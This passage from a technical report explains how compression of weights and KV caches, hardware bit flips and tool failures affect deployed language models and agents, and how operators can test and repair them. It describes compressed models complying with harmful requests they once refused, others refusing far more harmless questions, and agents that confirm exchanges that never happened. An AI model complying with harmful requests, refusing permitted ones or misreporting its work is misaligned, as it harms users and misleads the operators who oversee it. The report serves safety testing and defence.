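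Milder compression usually had little effect on refusals. At about 5 bits and above, no model's judged refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 points. The study still treats its 5-bit format only as a cautious starting point for review, and it rejected one of the six models at 4 bits in GGUF. An ordinary quality test would also have caught some of the failures. When AWQ and GPTQ damaged the refusals of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model's quality collapsed too.

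For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation between the two also changed direction from model to model. Each correlation is based on only a handful of compression levels, so some of the reversals may be chance, and the ten dangerous combinations are stronger evidence.

### The judges and the screening index

The refusal rates in the table come from software that searches for typical refusal phrases, and this method can be very inaccurate. In one combination, the software's refusal rate differed by 65 percentage points from the rate found by the study's main judge, the language model Gemma 3 12B.

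A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and on 91.1% of the answers to direct harmful requests. According to *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, none of the ten dangerous combinations changed category. But one of the ten looks doubtful on Gemma's labels. Phrase matching showed Llama 3.2 1B's refusals falling by 13.6 points in GGUF's 3-bit format, while Gemma's labels showed no change above 8.2 points for any model in that format, which is short of the 10-point threshold. A difference of this size doesn't matter for the losses of more than 50 points. No people checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes.

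The study also includes a quick screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index. Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and in this study those phrases became less regular as refusals weakened. The index combines changes in four measures: how often the most common opening appears, how many different openings there are, how evenly the model uses them, and how long its refusals are. Each change is scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted by how strongly it correlated with lost refusals.

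A score of 0.10 or more sends a model to full safety testing. This cut-off flagged 22 of the 45 compressed combinations, including all ten dangerous ones. With only ten dangerous cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The study chose the four features and the cut-off using the same 45 combinations, so the index may do worse on others, and it needs recalibrating for new models or formats. Counting different openings alone caught nine of the ten dangerous combinations. The index also needs a model's answers to harmful requests, and once a tester has collected those, labelling them directly takes little extra work.

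### What happens when the cache is compressed

Quantizing the KV cache can cause similar problems even when the weights are unchanged. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They measured the conditional flip rate, the share of refusals that turn into compliance, and compared it with perplexity, the usual measure of damage from compression.

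Perplexity shows how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 0.2, perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

The table shows results on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly worded harmful requests. Perplexity is relative to the same model with a 16-bit cache, so 1.03 means 3% higher.

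| Model | Bits in the cache | Relative perplexity | Refusal rate, before → after | Conditional flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 1.26 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.5 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 9.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 335 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
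| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

Compressing Mistral-7B to 4 bits made its behaviour less stable but hardly made it more compliant overall. The compressed model complied with 50 requests that the original had refused and refused about 44 that the original had answered, a split that chance alone could easily produce. Xu and colleagues use the model as their main example of a silent collapse because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity barely moved, but that figure leaves out the refusals it gained. The instability still matters if the 50 new answers are dangerous.

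At 3 bits, Yi-1.5-9B's perplexity rose by only a quarter, but its refusal rate fell by 17 points. LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its refusals while its perplexity almost quintupled. Safety can therefore fail before or after general quality does, and an operator can't predict which from a perplexity score.

With Qwen-2.5-7B, both collapsed. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 277 times the baseline, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed the damage. At 4 bits, perplexity was so high that the text was probably barely coherent, and the "compliant" answers may not have been useful. However, two people labelled a blinded sample of answers from four models, counting garbled ones as refusals, and got almost the same flip rate for Qwen as the automated judge.

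The models collapsed at different points, from 6 bits for Qwen to 2 bits for Gemma and LLaMA. With an 8-bit cache, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, and with 4 bits the overall refusal rate of ten of the eleven models changed by less than 4 percentage points. Losses were larger on harder requests. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B lost 13.3% of its refusals on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, compared with 3.7% on AdvBench. Longer prompts didn't consistently make the damage worse in two models tested with up to 8,192 tokens of added text.

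Different 8-bit formats can also affect refusals differently. Most of the experiments imitated compression by rounding numbers to evenly spaced values and converting them back. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B on vLLM, a common program for serving models, using its 8-bit floating-point formats. These use some of the bits for each number's magnitude, which leaves fewer for its digits. The format with 2 bits for the digits cut refusals from 99 of 100 requests to 69, and the one with 3 bits cut them to 93. Evenly spaced 8-bit rounding had flipped only 0.2% of refusals. A tester should therefore record the exact format as well as the number of bits.

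### When compression makes a model refuse more

Some models refused more harmful requests after compression. On HarmBench, a 3-bit cache raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 65.3% to 76.6% and Mistral-Small-24B's from 63.4% to 78.1%. Judged by these figures alone, both models would seem safer after compression.

But the same models refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set that includes safe questions with dangerous-sounding words, LLaMA refused 30.4% of the safe ones, up from 7.6%, and Mistral-Small refused 22.4%, up from 12.0%. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85% of the safe questions, up from 2%, while complying with 55% of the unsafe ones it had previously refused. A stricter system prompt doesn't reliably fix this. At 2 bits, adding one lowered Mistral-7B's flip rate by 35 points but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's by 11.

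### Why some models lose their refusals sooner

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the same effect that the number 30 had in the example. Each token's key and value are lists of numbers, and they call each position a channel. A few channels vary over a wide range and stretch the scale for all the others. Earlier research traced refusal to a few directions in the model's internal numbers. If the information behind refusal sits mainly in channels that vary over a narrow range, rounding can erase it while leaving most of what the model needs to predict ordinary text.

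They distinguish this from two other cases. In one, the refusal information is in the wide channels themselves, so giving each channel its own scale helps much less. In the other, the information is spread over many layers, where small errors add up and repairing one layer isn't enough.

A formula shows how much separate scales can reduce the rounding error in the channels that matter for refusal:

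reduction = 1 − (average squared range of those channels ÷ squared range of the widest channel)

When the widest channel has a range of 30, separate scales remove 99.9% of the squared error if the refusal channels have a range of 0.9, but only 19% if their range is 27.

The formula describes rounding error, and a smaller error doesn't guarantee a matching gain in refusals. The paper's estimate that refusal information is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the rest also depends on an assumption that the refusal directions carry very little of the total signal. This would explain the results but wasn't measured directly. A direct comparison of two models gives the estimate some support, since the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B. But Qwen's total rounding error was also about 4.5 times larger, which accounts for much of the difference.

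### Finding the damage and choosing a repair

The diagnosis takes four steps and about 35 minutes on a graphics processor:

1. Compress the cache of one layer at a time, leaving the others at 16 bits, and send at least 50 test prompts. The layer with the highest flip rate is the critical layer.
2. Count how many layers cause more than 10% or 20% of refusals to flip on their own.
3. At the critical layer, compare one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel. The share of flips that separate scales prevent is the "per-channel reduction". For Mistral-7B, the flip rate fell from 34.2% to 7.9%, a reduction of 1 − 7.9 ÷ 34.2 = 77%.
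4. Choose a repair. If the reduction is below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. If it is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, use one scale for every 64 channels. In the remaining cases, combine the two.

The repairs often worked well on AdvBench. The last column is calculated either from the number of protected layers or by assuming that each group of 64 numbers needs 32 extra bits for its scale and starting point.

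| Model | Bits in the cache | Repair | Conditional flip rate, before → after | Average bits per number with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 of 28 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8% → 2.7% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | One scale per 64 channels | 51.6% → 7.6% | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | One scale per 64 channels | 15.2% → 7.3% | 4.5 |
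| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 9.1 |

Xu and colleagues report the extra memory as 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but those figures are the shares of layers they protected. A 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so Qwen's repaired cache is about 21% larger, and Phi's is about three times as large. Phi's repair therefore needs more memory than a plain 8-bit cache, which flipped only 0.6% of the model's refusals. Before adopting a repair, an operator should check whether a milder form of compression would fit in the same memory.

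The paper reports that the diagnosis pointed to the right kind of repair for all nine of its main models, but its own choices of repair don't always follow the four steps. The steps call for combining the repairs when the reduction is between 30% and 70%. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B were both in that range, yet Yi got only the extra scales and Qwen only the protected layers. The paper also suggests using 20 prompts for the third step, which can be far too few. Across its random sets of 20 requests for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of results ranged from 0% to 100%.

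Protecting more of the model can make it less safe. On a smaller test set, Qwen's flip rate was 10.4% with its first two layers kept at 16 bits and 16.7% with its first four. Another technique, rotation, mixes the channels so that no single one stretches the scale. At 2 bits, it eliminated Gemma's flips but raised Qwen's flip rate from 80.2% to 92.4%. A repaired system therefore needs the same full safety test as the unrepaired one.

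### Can internal measurements predict the danger?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether internal measurements can reveal which compressed models are dangerous. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tried four such measurements on 17 of its combinations, and none reliably identified the dangerous ones. The direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every compressed model, even those that had stopped refusing. Neurons linked to safety took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but in harmless combinations as well as dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, present their diagnosis as a way to infer a model's vulnerability from its internal geometry.

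The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Per-channel reduction is measured by changing the model's internals and counting lost refusals, so it is partly a behavioural test. It is used to predict which repair is likely to help a model already known to be vulnerable. The other study used four measurements to look for danger without counting refusals, and it examined compressed weights rather than the cache. Neither study offers a reliable way to approve a model from its internals alone.

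### Stereotyped answers

Compression also puts safety properties other than refusals at risk. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested whether compressing the weights makes models fall back on stereotypes. They used 12,148 questions that can't be answered from the given text, so the right answer is always "unknown". For example, a question might mention a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old colleague and ask which of them struggled with the new software.

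Researchers ran three models at five levels of precision and asked every question five times. They then took the questions to which a model never gave the stereotyped answer at 16 bits, and counted how many got that answer at least once after compression.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
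| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Some of these changes would have happened without compression, because the models' answers varied slightly from run to run. That variation can't explain much, since at 8 bits the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions changed, including any changes caused by compression.

The average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% at 16 bits to 63% at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the models were losing the ability to withhold judgement. Part of the change may be a drift towards random guessing, which would produce a stereotyped answer a third of the time. Consistent with this, questions that had always drawn a stereotyped answer at 16 bits drew one only 71% of the time at 3 bits. These questions were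 far outnumbered by the others, so stereotyping still increased overall.

The abstract describes the loss as invisible to standard quality measures, with perplexity rising by less than 3% at 4 bits, but the paper's results show rises of up to 10.5%. Mistral-7B fits the abstract's description best. At 3 bits, it developed new stereotyped answers on more than a sixth of the questions, while its perplexity rose by only a tenth. Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which few people would overlook.

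### Protecting safety during compression

Some researchers change the compression method to preserve safety. Standard methods choose their settings to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also compares the compressed model with the version from before safety training. Its method pulls the compressed model's predictions towards those of the safety-trained model and pushes them away from the earlier version's, but only pushes on the tokens where those two versions differ most. The method needs ordinary text rather than a special safety dataset. Compressing a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the standard method it builds on.

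They tested their method with 4-bit weights and activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it runs. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench before compression, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with theirs, which recovers about half the loss. On Qwen2-7B, which scored 69.4 before compression, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 66.5 to 66.8. SafetyBench checks whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety. A model could pass it and still help with a dangerous request, so a refusal test is needed too.

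*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses compression to repair safety damage caused by further training. Training a model further on a company's own data can weaken its refusals, especially if the data contain harmful examples. The method first learns to separate the activations that harmful requests cause in the original, safe model from those that harmless requests cause. It then chooses compression settings that keep the harmless activations where they are and push the harmful ones further away.

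In one test where a tenth of the extra training data was harmful, safety repair cut the share of harmful answers from LLaMA2-7B from 44.2% to 8.7%. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair takes about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It uses mild 8-bit compression by default, so the result shows that safety repair can be combined with compression, but doesn't show that safety survives severe compression. The knowledge test also doesn't measure whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

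Another idea is to give the weights that matter most for safety more bits than the rest, much as protected layers do for the cache. Rath and Maliakkal suggest this for bias but didn't test it. Wee and colleagues describe an existing method, Q-resafe, that patches a model after compression. They object that it needs extra curated data and works only when the activations stay uncompressed.

### Testing the model that will run

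Most of the models in these studies are small, open and old. The newest in the main experiments, Mistral-Small-24B, dates from January 2025. Larger size helps preserve refusals but doesn't guarantee it. Mistral-Small kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache and lost only 1.2% of them at 3 bits, but Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% at 2 bits. An operator deploying a 2026 model should look for published safety tests of that exact model and format. Results for an older model from the same company are a poor substitute, since refusals collapsed at very different levels of compression even between Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

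If there is no such test, the paired test of 500 harmful requests described earlier works well, because the tester can keep everything but the precision the same. If the operator plans to compress both the weights and the cache, the test needs to compress them together, because two mild losses may add up to a serious one.

Suppose the shoe shop wants to compress its agent's cache at peak times. It could test caches of 8, 6 and 4 bits and allow only those that meet its 99% floor for refusing forbidden requests. An 8-bit cache might save enough memory. If the shop needs the 4-bit cache and the agent falls below the floor with it, the shop can try a repair and rerun the whole test, or send more customers to its staff.

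## Testing the effect of hardware errors

Unlike the rounding in a compressed model, a hardware error may change only one number, and at an unplanned time, but it can change that number by a huge amount.

### Wrong numbers without an alarm

A chip represents each bit as a voltage and reads it as 0 or 1 depending on whether the voltage is above or below a threshold. A particle of radiation can push the voltage across the threshold and flip the bit. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy but brings the voltages for 0 and 1 closer together, so a smaller disturbance can flip a bit. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, note that a lower supply voltage makes errors in on-chip memory more frequent. Heat and ageing affect how quickly circuits switch, so a processor may read a result before the circuit has settled on it.

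Memory chips catch many errors with error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that the chip stores with the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit and detects two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists errors that ECC can miss: three or more wrong bits, errors on unprotected connections, and errors in calculations. ECC only checks whether stored bits have changed, so if a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 44, the memory stores 44 and detects no error.

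Engineers call an unnoticed wrong result silent data corruption. An error caused by a passing disturbance, such as radiation, is a soft error and disappears when the processor repeats the work. A defective chip can keep making the same kind of error for months.

### One flipped bit

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. The common 16-bit format float16 uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

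value = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f ÷ 1024)

For 0.75, e is 14 and f is 512.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0 | 01110 | 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| **Last fraction bit flipped** | 0 | 01110 | 1000000001 | 0.7505 |
| **Top exponent bit flipped** | 0 | 11110 | 1000000000 | 49,152 |

A language model adds up thousands of products to calculate each of its intermediate numbers. A change of 0.0005 in one product barely affects the total, and the same token is still the most probable, but a value of 49,152 outweighs everything else in the sum.

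Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested how bit flips affect a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the yes/no questions in BoolQ. The model normally gets 84.0% of them right. Accuracy fell to 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit of one number while the model read the prompt, but stayed at 80% or more when they flipped a bit at any other position. If flips hit all 16 positions equally often, the top exponent bit alone would lower average accuracy by (84.0 − 62.8) ÷ 16 = 1.3 points. Random flips at that stage also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so this one position seems to account for nearly all the damage.

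The number format affects how much damage a bit flip can do. In bfloat16, which developers often use for training, eight of the 16 bits belong to the exponent, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10^38. A flip in an 8-bit integer can't produce such a huge value because the integer has a fixed range. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with quantised integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. A compressed model may therefore tolerate bit flips better than the original, even if compression has weakened its refusals.

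### How testers inject errors

Testers rarely have access to a faulty chip, so they use software that flips bits in a working one. The software selects a number in the model's data, flips one of its bits at a chosen moment and lets the model continue. Flipping a bit in a weight imitates a memory error and affects every later token until someone reloads the model, while a flip in an intermediate result imitates a calculation error that happens once.

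The tester then sorts the runs into three groups: no effect, a crash or other detected error, and a wrong output with no error reported. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that one random fault in the processor's instructions led to a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, averaged across models. With eight faults, the share was 85.6%. Eight independent faults would give 1 − 0.783^8 ≈ 86%, so the faults seem to have little effect on one another.

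Some tests inject a fixed number of flips, and others set an error rate. The rate is hard to interpret without this conversion:

expected flips = error rate × number of weights × bits per weight

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. An error rate of 10^−12 flips 0.1 bits on average, so about nine runs in ten contain no errors. A rate of 10^−9 flips 112 bits, and 10^−4 flips 11 million. A larger model gets more flips at the same rate, which may partly explain why some of the larger models Wen and colleagues tested degraded at lower error rates than smaller ones.

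A few bit flips cause most of the damage, so a small number of runs can easily miss it. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials with random bit flips in OPT-125M, a very small model with 8-bit weights. Most trials left perplexity near normal, but 26 pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. At that 5.2% failure rate, a tester who ran only ten trials would have a 59% chance of seeing no such collapse. A test report should give the share of catastrophic runs as well as the average score.

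### Where and when a flip does harm

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks. They injected one flip per run and repeated this ten times for each question. They had the software always pick the most probable token to make runs comparable. The table gives average accuracy across the models on BoolQ and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| When the flip occurs | BoolQ, calculation error | BoolQ, weight error | HumanEval, calculation error | HumanEval, weight error |
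|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No flip** | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| **While reading the prompt** | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| **At the first token** | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| **At a later token** | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

On BoolQ the first token contains the answer, so later errors don't matter. A program needs many correct tokens, and a damaged weight can affect all of them. The losses in the last row are small partly because the software chose the moment of each flip at random within a limit of 512 tokens, so some flips landed after the useful part of a short program. In one maths problem, errors at two tokens lowered accuracy by up to 10%, while errors at most other moments were harmless.

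The last three or four layers were the most sensitive, because fewer calculations remain to dampen an error. Within a layer, the model first expands each token's list of numbers and later compresses it. Errors did the least damage in the expansion step and the most in the compression step. An error in the compression step of Phi's last layer cut accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 76.8%. Errors in the KV cache lowered the score on a set of science questions by less than 1 point, though one layer's cache was much more fragile than its neighbour's.

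Wen and colleagues flipped bits in the weights at rates from 10^−12 to 10^−4 and measured the effect on competition maths and programming tasks. The layers' attention and feed-forward parts were the most sensitive (the feed-forward part contains the expansion and compression steps), and the table that turns tokens into numbers was the least. Size may partly explain this ranking, because the feed-forward part usually holds over 60% of the weights and so receives most of the flips at a given rate, a problem the single-flip design avoids.

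They also sorted the bad answers into four types: meaningless tokens, a switch between languages, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stop early. Faulty logic dominated at low error rates and meaningless tokens at high ones. In programming, the change was abrupt, and every corrupted answer was meaningless above an error rate of 10^−9.

This suggests that mild hardware errors are harder to notice than severe ones, but the evidence at the lowest rates is weak. Most runs at a rate of 10^−12 would have contained no bit flip, and these models also make logical mistakes on healthy hardware. A tester should count only answers that differ from those in the fault-free run.

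### How often real chips go wrong

The best measurements come from companies that train large models. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty processors. Only three had caused a visible training failure.

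That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 processors. Other companies' figures are similar. Altenbernd and colleagues cite Google, which saw disruptions every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta, which had six in a 54-day run. Meta used about 16,000 processors, so its rate was one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The problem also affects more than one manufacturer's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the faults Meta had to resolve when it added AMD processors to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's.

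At ByteDance's rate, an operator with eight processors would expect one incident in 28 years. But all of ByteDance's incidents traced back to faulty devices that could produce errors again, so most small operators will never have an incident and a few will have them repeatedly. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) cite reports from large operators that about 1 in 1,000 of their ordinary processors (CPUs) is defective.

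*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors, also at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical stress from heavy use, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. ECC counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy devices. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors, because many made errors only in certain operations or with certain input values. When engineers reran the work that had raised the alarm, some processors gave wrong results every time and others once in 100 million attempts.

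*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defective machines with healthy ones and found equally wide variation. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one part of the attention calculation were wrong on average. Another had fewer than one wrong value in 10 billion, and three made no errors in that experiment. The errors often came in bursts.

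Injected errors differ from real ones in kind as well as frequency. Most tests flip single bits in scattered parts of a model, while a defective chip repeatedly corrupts the same kind of calculation. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside a graphics processor and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors involved more than one bit. In one of ByteDance's cases, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10^20 sometimes gave almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

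Testers should also be careful with published error rates. Wen and colleagues give 10^−10 to 10^−8 as typical for on-chip memory at normal voltage, but don't state the period of time this covers. If that share of a model's weights were wrong at any moment, their results imply that ordinary servers would often produce gibberish. Flipping random bits is useful for finding a model's weak points, but to imitate a defective chip, a tester should keep the fault in one place and let it corrupt every calculation there in the first test, one in 100 in the next, and one in 10,000 in the last.

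### What protection costs

A checksum can catch an error in a matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a model's computing time. Suppose the input has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are 5 and 6. The results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The software also adds up the input's columns to get (4, 6), and multiplies these totals by the same weights to get 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. The results should add up to the same number, and 17 + 39 = 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 7, the total is 24 instead of 56, so the software repeats the calculation.

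Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the sensitive steps, which make up about 31% of the multiplication work, and recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy. They estimated the slowdown from the amount of arithmetic, so the actual slowdown could differ. Rounding also complicates the check, because it makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues located no faults with checksums calculated from bfloat16 results and had to use more precise totals. Their full system, which combined checksums with comparisons of work that training does twice anyway, slowed training by about 2.4%. In production they checked only a sample of the multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

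A simpler check is to generate the first token twice and start again if the two differ. This caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.4%. It can miss a damaged KV cache, since both attempts read the same cache. A defective processor might also make the same mistake twice, so the second attempt should run on a different one. For training, Park, Kim and colleagues ran every operation twice in *SpareTrain* with 3% to 14% overhead, by using idle time and calculations that training already repeats.

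Switching the most sensitive step to 8-bit integers looks less attractive. It raised Phi's accuracy on BoolQ under faults from 79.4% to 81.7%, but lowered its fault-free accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%. At those figures, the change improves overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 31% of requests, which is far above the rate on any healthy server.

### Does safety survive random errors?

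Almost all of this research measures accuracy. Huang and colleagues' closest test to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions but doesn't cover refusals. A calculation error at the first token lowered the average TruthfulQA score from 62.8% to 60.4%, a smaller drop than on BoolQ.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) measures safety by injecting random faults into three models working as agents. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the faults hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. In a second test, the agents could take harmful actions.

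| Model | Successful attacks, without → with faults | Harmful actions, without → with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

The rise for Qwen3.6 may be due to chance. All the fault-free rates for harmful actions are multiples of 1/18, which suggests very few runs. If there were 18 runs without faults and about 90 with them, a 9-point gap would be unremarkable. The paper also points out that averages can hide individual faults that weaken security. These results don't establish whether safety or usefulness fails first under random errors.

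Calculation errors did the most harm to yes/no answers at the first token, and the earlier experiment with fewer active experts showed that a brief disturbance around that point can decide whether a model refuses. These results are a reason to test directly how calculation errors affect refusals, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

The tester could use the set of 500 harmful requests. Suppose the system refuses 480 of them without faults. The tester repeats those 480 with the top exponent bit flipped in one number at the first token, and the system now complies with 48, a conditional flip rate of 10%. With flips at the other 15 positions, the rate is 0.2%. A bit flip at a random position would then have a 10% ÷ 16 + 0.2% × 15 ÷ 16 = 0.8% chance of undoing a refusal. Such flips are very rare on healthy hardware, so the overall risk there is negligible.

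But a defective chip's errors don't fall on random bits. If they always affect the top exponent bit, the model could answer 10% of the requests it would normally refuse, for every customer whose requests the chip handles, while the chip's temperature and ECC count look normal. The operator should therefore report the 10% as well as the 0.8%. It can also regularly send the same prompts to each server, with the software set to give identical results on healthy hardware, and withdraw any server whose results differ from the others'.

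## Testing agents when tools and services fail

An agent with working hardware and a full reasoning budget can still fail because it depends on tools that other people maintain. For example, a stock database may time out, a supplier may rename a field, or a payment service may carry out a request but never reply. A tester can simulate these faults with a program that sits between the agent and its tools and alters or withholds some replies.

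### Four stages of handling a fault

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop wants to exchange a pair for size 42, but a delayed update makes the stock service return −3 pairs. The agent has to notice the problem, change its plan, recover the task and report what happened.

| Stage | Good response | Bad response | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | Treats −3 as a mistake | Takes −3 to mean "sold out" | Whether the next message treats the result as a problem |
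| **Changing plan** | Asks again, or checks the warehouse system | Repeats the same call ten times | Whether the next action differs from the failed one |
| **Recovering** | Reserves a pair that is really in stock | Leaves the exchange undone | The final state of the order database |
| **Reporting** | Tells the customer what it did and what it couldn't check | Confirms an exchange that never happened | The final message, compared with the database |

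A test that records only whether the exchange went through doesn't show why it failed. If the agent missed the problem, it needs checks on the data it receives. If it noticed the problem but had nowhere else to look, it needs a second source of stock figures. An agent can also recover without noticing the problem if it happens to consult the warehouse system.

### Which faults agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured most of these stages separately. Agents worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel agency and a share-trading account. Each faulty run contained one of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call, or a corrupted value. The first three produced an error message. The corrupted value arrived as a normal result, but with a number off by 20% to 60%, an item missing from a list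 or the wrong content in a field.

The six models were a reasoning and a non-reasoning version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Of the 1,920 runs, 1,694 counted, because the fault never occurred in the others. A language model that was not told whether there was a fault judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a person's on 86% of the 92 runs that both labelled.

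Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit faults, with less than half a point between the three kinds. They noticed only 58.8% of the corrupted values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate in faulty runs, the tester can remove them:

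share really noticed = (reports with a fault − reports without) ÷ (1 − reports without)

By this estimate, agents actually notice 44% of silent faults (corrupted values) and 88% of explicit faults. The 44% is (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8).

The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them equally often. The paper concludes that agents react to the error message, not the content of the result. An agent can read an error message without knowing the subject, but to spot a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank. Some corrupted values may also have been impossible to spot, since a share price that is 20% too high can look normal. A tester should therefore note for each wrong value whether the agent had any information that contradicted it.

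Asking the agent to briefly check every result made little difference. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points in the reasoning version, and both increases could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not include this instruction for any other model family.

Reasoning didn't help either. Compared with their non-reasoning counterparts, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so it counted an agent that noticed a fault and changed its plan without comment as having missed the fault. This could explain part of the gap. The effect was clearest in Qwen3. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few to show how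 reasoning models behave in general, but operators shouldn't assume that the reasoning version checks its data more carefully.

### Noticing is not recovering

A task counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. The baseline is the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs.

| Fault | Noticed | Same end state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
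| **None** | 26.8% (false alarms) | 63.3% | 0 |
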